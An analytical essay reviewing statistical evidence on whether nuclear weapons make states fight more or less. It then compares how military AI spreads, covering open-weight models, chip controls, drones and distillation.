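No one can observe how India and Pakistan would have behaved without nuclear weapons, so political scientists have compared thousands of pairs of states to see whether those with nuclear weapons fight more or less than similar ones without them. Their findings conflict, largely because they disagree about which states are similar.

### Pairs, years and disputes

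In most of these studies, each observation is a pair-year, meaning two states in one calendar year. France and Germany in 1965 are one observation, and the same pair in 1966 is another. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) uses data on 167 countries, 14,566 pairs and 566,221 pair-years from 1954 to 2010.

For each pair-year, researchers record whether either state threatened, displayed or used force against the other. They usually take this from the Correlates of War project's list of "militarised interstate disputes", which range from threats to full-scale wars. A dispute generally counts as a war once about 1,000 people have died in battle. There was no dispute in 99.5 per cent of Bailo and Goldsmith's pair-years.

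Researchers then estimate how much each feature of a pair changes its chance of fighting. The commonest method is logistic regression. If *p* is the chance of war in a pair-year, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a feature of the pair, such as the distance between the capitals, the ratio of military power, the number of years since the last dispute, or whether both states have nuclear weapons. The computer finds the values of *a* and *b* that fit the record best. Raising *x*₁ by one multiplies the odds of war by e to the power *b*₁, so a coefficient of −0.69 halves the odds. The other features are controls. Distant states seldom fight, for example, so a researcher who left out distance might attribute peace between Britain and China to nuclear weapons when geography explains more of it.

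### Why nuclear states are not a random sample

Bailo and Goldsmith give average conflict levels for three kinds of pair, on a scale where 0 means a year without a dispute.

| States with nuclear weapons | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

On these averages, two nuclear states have disputes about 25 times as often as two states without nuclear weapons. But governments build nuclear weapons mostly because they already have dangerous enemies, while most pairs in the top row have never had anything to fight about. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the states that got the weapons were different before they got them.

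An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. There are 100 pairs of rival countries, which fight in 10 per cent of years, and 10,000 ordinary pairs, which fight in 0.1 per cent. Twenty of the rival pairs acquire nuclear weapons, which halve their risk to 5 per cent. All the remaining pairs, taken together, fight in about 0.18 per cent of years. The nuclear pairs therefore fight about 28 times as often as the rest, even though the weapons made them less likely to fight.

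Selection can also make nuclear weapons look better at preventing war than they are. Bell and Miller (discussed below) point out that most nuclear states are not neighbours and that even a conventional war between great powers would be ruinous. Such states might have stayed at peace without nuclear weapons.

Another problem is that conflict is often common while a state is pursuing nuclear weapons, as Sobek, Foster and Robison found in *Conventional Wisdom?* (2012). If a researcher compares a state's years with the bomb to the years just before, the bomb may seem to have reduced conflict when only the dangerous period of pursuing it has ended. A government deciding whether to start a programme should compare having the bomb with never having tried to get it.

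The 44 symmetric pairs also differ in how much conflict they had, and 25 of them had none. India and Pakistan account for under 2 per cent of the symmetric pair-years but more than a quarter of the total conflict in them. Five pairs (India and Pakistan, the United States and Russia, the United States and China, the United States and Pakistan, and Russia and China) account for roughly 85 per cent of the conflict, so any average for "nuclear pairs" mostly reflects those five.

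### Sixty-two wars and none

The main statistical exchange began with *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009), whose findings partly support both camps. It found that disputes and war were both more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war were much lower, but the two states took more risks in smaller disputes, which fits the stability–instability paradox.

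In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reran Rauchhaus's data and code. They reported that his results implied an absurdly large effect, with two nuclear states some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, and they traced the size of that effect to a computational error.

The raw counts show why a computer could go so wrong. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, sets them out from Rauchhaus's data:

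| | Pair-years with war | Pair-years without war |
|---|---|---|
| Both states have nuclear weapons | 0 | 805 |
| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 |

Logistic regression estimates the coefficient that makes the observed record most likely. Because the top row has no wars, a coefficient of −5 fits better than −4, −6 fits better than −5, and so on without limit. There is no best value, so the software reports whatever number it had reached when it stopped. Statisticians call this problem separation. A 2.7-million-fold effect corresponds to a coefficient of about −14.8.

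Bell and Miller's two main changes were to use a penalised form of regression, which shrinks extreme coefficients so that the estimates are always finite, and to account for how much each pair had fought before both states had nuclear weapons. With these changes, the difference in war between symmetric pairs and others was no longer statistically significant, and neither was the difference in small disputes. Rauchhaus's evidence for the paradox had apparently come from rivalries that existed before the weapons.

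With so few cases, the choice of penalty can decide the answer. When nuclear weapons are the only variable in the equation, the standard penalty is equivalent to adding half an observation to each of the four cells in the table. That barely changes the bottom row, but it puts half a war in the top one. The war rate for symmetric pairs becomes 0.06 per cent a year, about four and a half times the rate for all other pairs, even though the data contain no war between symmetric pairs. Beiser-McGrath shows that this can happen whenever both the event and its supposed cause are rare, and recommends a different penalty that cannot reverse the direction of the result. In *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2017), Carlisle Rainey found that the standard penalty often puts more information into the estimate than a very sceptical researcher would.

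The likelihood ratio test can check for an effect without any penalty. It compares how well the data fit if the treatment makes no difference with how well they fit if it does. *Hypothesis Tests under Separation* (Rainey 2023) shows that the usual significance test, the Wald test, is useless here. Given 500 successes with a treatment and 500 failures without it, standard software reports a Wald *p*-value of 0.998, as if the treatment did nothing. For the raw counts on nuclear weapons and war given earlier, without controls, the likelihood ratio test gives a *p*-value of about 0.64, which is no evidence of an effect.

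At the average rate for other pairs, 805 pair-years would produce about 0.11 wars, so the most likely result is none, with or without nuclear deterrence. An optimist can fairly object that the average is the wrong comparison, because the United States and the Soviet Union were far more likely to fight than Tanzania and Turkey. If symmetric pairs would have fought ten times as often as the average pair without nuclear weapons, the expected number of wars would be 1.1, with a one in three chance of none. The absence of war would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if they would have fought about 27 times as often. That multiple is not unreasonable for the worst rivals, but choosing it requires a judgement about whether the Cold War would have stayed cold without the bomb, which has long been disputed.

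The count of zero wars between nuclear-armed states is itself open to dispute. Bailo and Goldsmith treat Kargil as having passed the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Another list of wars counts the Soviet Union, which had tested its first bomb in 1949, as a participant in the Korean War against the United States. Moving a single war into the top row would give symmetric pairs a rate of 0.12 per cent, about nine times the rate for all other pairs. Because the finding depends so heavily on how one war is coded, it is not a sound basis for policy in either direction.

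### Do nuclear weapons make states bolder?

There are many more asymmetric pairs, in which only one state has nuclear weapons, and researchers can say more about them. Bell and Miller found that these pairs had more small disputes than others but not more wars. They thought the pattern fitted better with nuclear states widening their interests and starting disputes with countries they had never fought before. They did not think nuclear states were relying on the bomb to protect them while they attacked stronger enemies. They suggested that a nuclear-armed Iran would behave much as before towards Israel, Iraq and Saudi Arabia but have new disputes with other neighbours in the Gulf.

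The statistical evidence that nuclear weapons embolden the states that own them is weaker than it looked. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and North Korea's missile tests make the idea easy to believe, as Suh (2022) notes in *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*. But in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, Suh (2023) reexamined Bell and Miller's evidence that nuclear states start more military disputes than other states, and challenged two of their choices.

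The first was to include every pair of states in the world. Two states on different continents without significant navies will never fight, and including thousands of such pairs makes any active power look aggressive by comparison. The second was to pool all the observations, as though every pair-year came from the same population once the controls were in place. The United States gets into many disputes because it is a superpower with forces all over the world, and controls for military strength and distance may not capture all of that. In a pooled regression, the leftover difference can then appear to be an effect of nuclear weapons. One common remedy is to compare each pair only with itself at other times, but a state that has had the bomb for nearly the whole period has few years without it to use for comparison.

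When Suh used other methods to account for these differences between pairs, the emboldening effect was fragile, but there was a robust deterrent effect, with nuclear states less likely to be the target of a military dispute. Suh had also found, in *Three Essays on Nuclear Operations, Capabilities, and International Conflict* (Suh 2022), that several earlier results depend on how nuclear capability is measured. Many studies record only whether a state has any warheads, though a warhead should deter an opponent less if it cannot reach them.

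Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had reached a similar conclusion about deterrence in *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009), using a different dataset of international crises from 1945 to 2000. After allowing for two kinds of selection, they found that opponents of nuclear states held back from violent aggression. However, the weapons had little effect on how often crises happened, and states with nuclear weapons programmes got into more of them. The similar results from two datasets give some reason to trust the finding about deterrence, although both datasets contain the same few nuclear states.

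The evidence is less clear on whether nuclear weapons help a state get what it wants. In a companion article, *Winning with the bomb* (2009), Beardsley and Asal find that nuclear states prevailed more often against non-nuclear opponents, and that their crises were much shorter than those between two non-nuclear states. But Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Bell and Miller cite, find that nuclear weapons offer little help in coercion. Part of the difference is that Beardsley and Asal count a state as prevailing if it gains concessions or if its opponent drops its demands. By that definition, a nuclear state wins even if it only keeps what it had, which is deterrence as much as coercion.

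Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, asked in 2009 whether experience with nuclear weapons matters. He studied reciprocation, in which a state answers a military challenge with its own threat or use of force. States that had recently acquired nuclear weapons were more likely to reciprocate, and their own challenges were more likely to be reciprocated. Both effects reversed as the years passed. These findings fit both Waltz's hope that governments learn what the weapons are good for and the pessimists' fear that the early years are dangerous.

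It is hard to know how far learning explains the growing caution of the states with the longest nuclear experience. These states are also great powers that settled their worst disputes during the Cold War, so their caution may have had other causes. But India and Pakistan have had nuclear weapons for more than thirty years, and their exchanges of fire have become more violent. Bell and Miller later discussed the limits of nuclear learning in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror*.

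### States without the bomb that fight states with it

Countries without nuclear weapons have fought nuclear-armed states, even though nuclear weapons should deter countries that cannot retaliate in kind, if they deter anyone. China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Vietnam fought China in 1979. In *Tempting Fate*, Avey counts sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, compared with nineteen between non-nuclear states.

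Avey says that wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state happen about as often as wars between two non-nuclear states. But Bailo and Goldsmith's data contain about ten times as many pair-years in which neither state has nuclear weapons as pair-years in which only one does. Dividing wars by pair-years gives pairs with one nuclear state roughly eight times the rate of war. This figure is imprecise because the counts of wars and pair-years start in different years. It also does not show that nuclear weapons cause wars, because the United States has fought far from home for reasons that have little to do with its nuclear weapons.

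Avey's explanation is that the non-nuclear side does think about the bomb and tries to keep its use unattractive. Using a nuclear weapon has serious drawbacks even against a state that cannot retaliate with one. It may destroy whatever the war is about, harm friendly countries nearby, draw in new enemies or persuade other governments to build nuclear weapons of their own. These drawbacks are enough to prevent nuclear use as long as the nuclear state is not in serious danger, so its opponent limits its war aims and looks for outside powers who will urge restraint.

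This implies that a weak country has more freedom to fight a nuclear state than a strong one does, because a strong army might threaten the nuclear state's survival and make the weapons worth using. Wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states should therefore occur mostly when the nuclear side has a large conventional advantage, and in Avey's data they do.

Another possible reason for that pattern is that strong non-nuclear states get their way without fighting. Avey tests this in *Counting Wars in Nuclear Monopoly*, an appendix to the book. About 90 per cent of disputes between nuclear and non-nuclear states ended in a draw. Of those that stopped short of war and had a winner, the nuclear state won 41 and the non-nuclear state won 20. The non-nuclear states that won were typically weaker than those that lost. Measured by military spending per soldier, the typical winner was at an 8 to 1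 disadvantage and the typical loser at 4 to 1. These results don't support the explanation, though the numbers are small and it is often hard to say who won a dispute.

The 1973 attack on Israel does not fit the theory well. Egypt had the kind of limited aim Avey has in mind, since it was fighting over territory that Israel had occupied for only six years, yet Israel reportedly armed aircraft with nuclear weapons. A non-nuclear state can misjudge how threatened its opponent feels.

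### Building a pair that never existed

Bailo and Goldsmith object to most of this literature. Studies of single cases tend to pick India and Pakistan or the two superpowers, which became famous because they seemed to fit the paradox. Studies of all pairs of countries give Botswana and Costa Rica as much weight as India and Pakistan. The important question is how India and Pakistan would have behaved after 1990 if neither had had the bomb. The study counts both as nuclear states from that year.

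To estimate this they used synthetic control, a method that economists developed for cases with no good comparison. It works as follows:

1. Collect a pool of other pairs with a similar history of conflict, leaving out symmetric pairs and any pair that includes India or Pakistan. The pools held between 17 and 27 pairs.
2. Give each pair in the pool a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and average them. The computer picks the weights that bring the average as close as possible to the real pair before 1990, on past conflict and 21 other measures such as distance, trade, alliances and military strength.
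3. Follow the same weighted average after 1990. If the real pair pulls away from it, the difference is the estimated effect of nuclear weapons.

The method uses the weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … that minimize the gap between *x* and *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, where *x* describes the real pair before acquisition and *x*₁, *x*₂, … describe the other pairs. Differences on measures that predict conflict well count for more.

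Only three nuclear rivalries had enough history before both sides were armed.

| Real pair | Both nuclear from | Main parts of the synthetic pair | Typical error before that year | Real conflict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel 57%, Greece–Turkey 32%, Nicaragua–Costa Rica 11% | 0.64 | Much higher than synthetic |
| China–India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica 53%, Greece–Turkey 35%, Honduras–El Salvador 12% | 1.03 | About the same, close to zero |
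| North Korea–United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia 35%, Greece–Turkey 29%, Yugoslavia–Turkey 18%, China–Thailand 17% | 1.20 | Lower than synthetic |

So one of the three cases fits the paradox. Bailo and Goldsmith also tested a narrower version from Powell's model, in which small wars should increase only when the weaker state cares more about the dispute. This version explains the lack of change between China and India, because Bailo and Goldsmith judge that neither country cared greatly about the border. It fails for North Korea, which is much weaker than the United States and has far more at stake.

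Of the three results, North Korea's is the least reliable. It has the poorest fit and only four years of data after 2006, and North Korea may not have had a weapon it could deliver by missile until years later. The scoring also leaves out some of the violence. In 2010 a torpedo, almost certainly North Korean, sank a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors, but the scoring did not count their deaths because the pair under study was North Korea and the United States.

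Even the positive result for India and Pakistan is open to question. More than half of the synthetic pair is Egypt and Israel, who signed a peace treaty in 1979. Without nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan might not have been as peaceful in the 1990s as the synthetic pair, especially since the uprising in Kashmir had begun before 1990. The measure of conflict is a five-year average, and its scale for deaths stops at 1,000, so the years around Kargil score higher than those around the wars of 1965 and 1971, which killed many more people. The jump in the data reflects more constant fighting, which a reader could easily mistake for worse fighting.

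The method does not work for the United States and the Soviet Union, because there is too little history before both were armed. Bailo and Goldsmith looked instead at plain graphs of conflict over time. Conflict between China and the Soviet Union rose after China's first nuclear test in 1964, but it faded after two decades and was not clearly different from its level before 1949. Their work is good evidence against the paradox as a general law, but much weaker evidence about where the paradox might hold, because three cases are too few to establish the conditions for a theory.

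These results need not contradict Kroenig and Trager, who compared symmetric pairs only with one another. Acquiring the bomb might have little average effect on small conflicts, while differences in how secure the two arsenals are still matter. But Kroenig and Trager's data end in 1992, so they cover only the first few years in which India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons, and none in which North Korea did.

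### Fighting through others

All these outcomes cover only what two governments do to each other directly, so they leave out conflicts in which one government backs an armed group against the other. The United States armed Afghan rebels against the Soviet army in the 1980s, and Pakistan has supported militants in Kashmir. Such conflicts can kill many people without either government openly attacking the other.

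Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. They added a measure of indirect conflict to the existing data and found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly than other pairs. If they are right, nuclear weapons may have moved some of the violence between rivals to third countries, and counting only direct fighting would make that shift look like peace.

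This finding may again reflect selection, since great powers have the money and foreign contacts to arm rebels in other countries, and they did so long before 1945. A stronger test would be whether pairs of states turned to indirect conflict after both had acquired the bomb, and whether they did so more than equally powerful rivals without it. Still, the finding bears directly on expected deaths, because the deaths in a proxy war that kills a million Afghans belong in that total just as deaths in a war on the Rhine would.

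### What so few pairs can establish

The studies compare different groups and measure different things, so many of their findings are compatible.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchhaus | Symmetric and asymmetric pairs with all others | War and smaller disputes | Symmetric: far less war, more small disputes. Asymmetric: more of both |
| Bell and Miller | The same, with past conflict and a penalty | War and smaller disputes | Symmetric: no significant difference. Asymmetric: more small disputes only |
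| Suh | Nuclear with non-nuclear states, allowing for differences between pairs | Starting a dispute or being its target | Emboldening fragile, deterrence robust |
| Horowitz | New with experienced nuclear states | Reciprocated challenges | More at first, fewer later |
| Beardsley and Asal | Nuclear states, and states with programmes, with others | Crises and violence in them | Opponents less violent; programmes bring more crises |
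| Beardsley and Asal | Asymmetric with other pairs | Who prevails in a crisis, and how fast | The nuclear state, more often and sooner |
| Avey | Asymmetric pairs with pairs without the bomb | Wars, 1945–2010 | Sixteen against nineteen |
| Kroenig and Trager | Stable with unstable symmetric pairs | Disputes, 1950–1992 | More where the balance is stable |
| Bailo and Goldsmith | Three real pairs with synthetic ones | Level of conflict | More in one case of three |
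| Atwell and Logan | Symmetric pairs with others | Indirect conflict | More |

The firmest results concern pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons. Such pairs have had sixteen wars and hundreds of disputes, enough to reject the idea that non-nuclear states will not dare to fight a nuclear one. Having the bomb also seems fairly likely to make a state a less frequent target.

For wars between two nuclear states, the record rules out only extreme claims, such as a 2.7-million-fold effect. The data are consistent with either a large pacifying effect or no effect. More years of data will reduce this uncertainty only slowly, because another year of peace between Washington and Moscow is mostly a repeat observation of the same relationship.

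Two nuclear states have never fought a nuclear war, so the record gives only an upper limit on the risk. The five most quarrelsome pairs have together spent about 270 years with nuclear weapons on both sides. If each pair had faced an annual risk of 1.1 per cent, three nuclear wars would have been expected by now, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5 per cent. A higher risk is therefore unlikely, but a lower one remains plausible. In the earlier example of a nuclear war that kills 20 million people, arming stopped saving lives once the annual risk passed 0.0075 per cent. Ruling out a risk that small by the same method would take 40,000 pair-years without a nuclear war, or 4,000 years for ten hostile pairs.

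## Whether military AI spreads more easily than nuclear weapons

Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so statisticians have few cases to study. Military AI seems to be spreading much faster. But the term covers both a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips and a $300 part for a small drone, and there is little reason to expect the two to spread at the same speed.

### What slowed the bomb

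Secrecy did little to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that key ideas would leak even from an AI project guarded as closely as Los Alamos.

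The material was much harder to get than the ideas. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. If the leftover uranium still contains 0.3 per cent, each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes

(90 − 0.3) / (0.71 − 0.3) ≈ 219 kilograms

of natural uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, which means processing about six tonnes of natural uranium, usually in a large plant full of centrifuges. The alternative is plutonium, which requires a reactor and a second plant to separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

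Plants that make material for nuclear weapons need specialized equipment that other governments can refuse to export, and satellites and inspectors can often find these plants. But Iraq hid its enrichment work from inspectors in the 1980s, so inspections are more likely to slow a determined state than to stop it.

American pressure also did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s the United States made South Korea, which depended on American troops for its defence, drop a plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. Sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests came too late to stop either country. The threat of sanctions probably works better on a government that has not yet decided to build a bomb, because that government has less invested in the project.

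In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons required treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think the effort was at least partly enforceable because the need for enriched uranium is so hard to get around.

| | Nuclear weapons | Military AI |
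|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips for the largest models; ordinary commercial parts for small drones |
| Cost | Usually billions of dollars for a first arsenal | Very high for a new frontier model, but falling fast for any given level of ability |
| Copying | Every warhead needs its own material | Copying a model is almost free, though running it takes chips |
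| Visibility | Satellites and inspectors can often find the plants | Large data centres are visible, but a model on a private server is not |
| Civilian use | Reactors are common, but weapons-grade material has few civilian uses | Most of the technology has civilian uses |
| Owner | Governments | Mostly private companies, which sell it or give it away |

Military AI looks easier to spread than nuclear weapons by almost every measure in the table. The main exception is advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The table leaves out the difficulty an army faces in using the technology it acquires, which is probably a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

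### From frontier models to cheap drones

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time, are the kind of military AI most like fissile material, because governments can restrict access to them. The developer usually keeps the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, on its own computers and sells access over the internet, so a government can cut off users abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

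A foreign army would be unwise to depend on a model that Washington can switch off. An open-weight model avoids that problem because its trained parameters are published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that open weights would let governments customise Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and run it on their own systems. Companies outside China also release such models. In November, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the French company Mistral had released the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week that Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

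On tests of cyberattack and cyberdefence, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This is the most useful recent figure for military purposes on how far open models lag behind closed ones. It comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry and a colleague, which the research group Epoch AI published on 16 October 2026.

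Different estimates come from CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre; from its British counterpart, AISI, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; and from the engineer Sebastian Raschka, whose figures appear in Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

| Published | By | Compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
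| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open with closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open with closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Open with closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Open models on release with earlier closed ones, general ability | Mostly 2–6 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind, while CAISI, whose tests included questions developers had not seen, found a gap of eight months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers may be training their models towards the published questions, intentionally or not.

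The gap also changes quickly. In July 2026 Kimi K3 ranked above the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that by November the best American model scored 65 on one widely used index and the best Chinese model 47, and suggested the gap might grow to nine months. A change in how the index is calculated explains some of that difference. By any of these figures, the lead is months long, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb and China took nineteen.

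A group that has a model's weights also needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 fills about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top one. Most governments could afford the hardware for Kimi K3, but most militias would have to rent it or use a weaker model.

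AISI's tests give some idea of what a weaker model can do. One simulates a company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, got as far as a closed model released less than seven months before it. A run cost $85 with the closed models, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far. Nobody was defending the network, so a real attack would be harder. But the developer of an open model cannot withdraw it after release, and users can often remove its safeguards easily.

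Targeting and command software spreads more slowly because a model is only one part of it. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps American officers choose targets. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) cites an official who said that image-recognition software raised the number of targets processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude raised the number to 5,000.

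American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Maven could apparently process nearly fifteen times as many a day, so something other than the software must have limited the pace, such as aircraft, munitions or commanders' judgement. Maven has also been in development since 2017. A rival that downloads a comparable language model still has to build the sensors and secure networks around it and train the staff.

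Cheap drones have spread furthest. Iran flew its first prototype, the Mohajer-1, in 1985 to watch Iraqi troops, and later developed about a dozen models, some with parts from foreign companies such as Siemens. It became a leading supplier of armed drones and equipped a network of Shiite militias with them (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). It also sent thousands to Russia, which has since built tens of thousands more from Iranian designs. No nuclear state has supplied its weapons to others on anything like this scale.

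Most of these drones contain little AI. In Ukraine, where the technology is advancing fastest, a pilot usually flies the drone, and software takes over for the last stretch if jamming cuts the link. Steckler reports that one Ukrainian company sells the guidance module for $300, and cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If the drone itself costs $500, the module cuts the cost of each drone that reaches its target from about $3,300, at a 15 per cent success rate, to about $1,070, at 75 per cent. Even a poor army would buy the module at that price, although Steckler adds that the strikes remain imprecise.

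Full autonomy is much further off. A small drone can carry only a small computer, and the best object-recognition models that can run on such a computer perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions. American marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. In January 2026 the head of the company that makes the $300 module called claims about drone swarms "overstated".

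### What Horowitz expected

Michael Horowitz, who had studied how experience changes the behaviour of nuclear states, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI was more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a missile. If companies kept making the important advances, and armies needed much the same algorithms as civilians, many countries would soon have the technology and the first to get it would gain little. But if the best military uses came from defence laboratories, or if computing power became too expensive for all but the richest countries, the leading countries would keep their advantage.

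Horowitz also warned that owning a technology does not mean being able to fight with it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but thought of it mainly as a way to spot targets for battleships. Japan and the United States used carriers as floating airfields and overtook Britain. Britain lacked what Horowitz calls adoption capacity, the money and organisational change that a military needs before a technology gives it real power.

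Acquiring nuclear weapons took a lot of money but less organisational change than military AI may require. An air force that could drop a large conventional bomb could learn to drop an atomic one, and if Waltz was right about small arsenals, a state could gain most of the deterrent benefit without changing how its army fought. Keeping the weapons safe was harder, as Sagan showed. A military that wants the full benefit of AI may have to change how it trains soldiers, buys equipment, stores data and gives orders.

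Steckler, a former army aviation officer, found eight kinds of obstacle to autonomous drones in the United States: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. His evidence includes the twelve years the US Army spent replacing a fitness test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. In 2024 the manager of an army AI programme said that its data was unlabelled and "spread out all over the place". The navy records only a tiny share of the data its warships produce.

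Steckler thinks a war for survival would remove many of these obstacles, because it would bring in money and make officers more willing to try new methods. But it would not quickly produce replacements for the Chinese parts in American drones, or factories able to make millions of drones. He wants to keep some obstacles, such as testing and human responsibility for the use of force, because soldiers will not rely on weapons they distrust.

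Horowitz was right that commercial technology spreads quickly and that armed forces are slow to adopt it. Expensive computing has also preserved part of the leaders' advantage, as he thought it might. His argument leaves uncertain who benefits overall, because a powerful army has more money to spend on AI but also more habits and equipment to give up.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security thinks America's rivals are benefiting. In *Losing the War of the Future* (*Foreign Affairs*, June 2026), he argues that the United States has no lasting advantage in drones or AI and will not be able to gain one. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone perhaps $35,000. American forces struck Iran more than 13,000 times, yet Iran launched over 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles at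 countries in the region, killed seven American service members and kept its hold on the Strait of Hormuz.

These figures show that a weaker state can now do expensive damage far from the front line, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Iranian missiles, a much older technology, destroyed the most valuable American aircraft lost in the war, an E-3 early warning plane. Most Shahed-type drones simply fly to preset coordinates. Iran also suffered far more damage than it caused, so the war is better evidence that cheap weapons help a weaker state hold out than that they make it equal to a stronger one. Drones may matter less in a war over Taiwan, where the distances are much greater. China has the world's largest drone industry but is still buying large numbers of crewed aircraft and warships.

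Scharre is more convincing about adoption. He notes that most wars are between opponents with similar technology, and the political scientist Stephen Biddle found an average technology gap of less than three years in land wars from 1956 to 1992. When technology is similar, success depends more on how well each side uses its weapons. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an August 2026 article from the US Army War College, likewise blames American institutions more than American technology. It recommends judging weapons by their cost per effect and testing new ones on the battlefield with allies.

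The need to adapt therefore slows armies much more than it slows small groups that want to cause damage. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone planning a cyberattack does not have to reorganise first. A militia with an open-weight model may be able to use it long before a large army has finished writing the rules for its own model.

### How the technology leaks

The most obvious way for AI to spread is for its developer to publish the weights. Anyone who downloads them has a finished model and needs only the chips to run it. By contrast, even a government that obtained secret nuclear designs still had to do most of the work. Libya bought centrifuge plans and parts from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, and gave up in 2003 without having made a bomb.

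Falling costs make those chips affordable. Running a model about as good as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, cost about $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) three years ago and costs $0.40 now, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. That is a 50-fold fall, or about 73 per cent a year. If the cost of developing a given ability fell at the same rate, an ability that cost $1 billion to develop would cost $20 million three years later and $400,000 after six.

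The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have found ways around the rules. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. Chinese companies have also rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, which lets them use American chips without bringing them into China. American officials tightened the rules on these rentals in November. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai, also called Zhipu, has allegedly delayed releases since then because it has less access to advanced chips.

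American policy has not been consistent, though. In January 2026 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, one of its more powerful chips, although none had arrived by April. Controls on large data centres also do little to limit small chips. Investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson processors in Russian and Ukrainian drones, and Russia gets its supply through grey-market dealers.

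Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, often through many accounts, and saves the answers along with any reasoning it can see. It then trains its own model to produce similar responses. The company doesn't need the stronger model's weights, and the training can take far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch.

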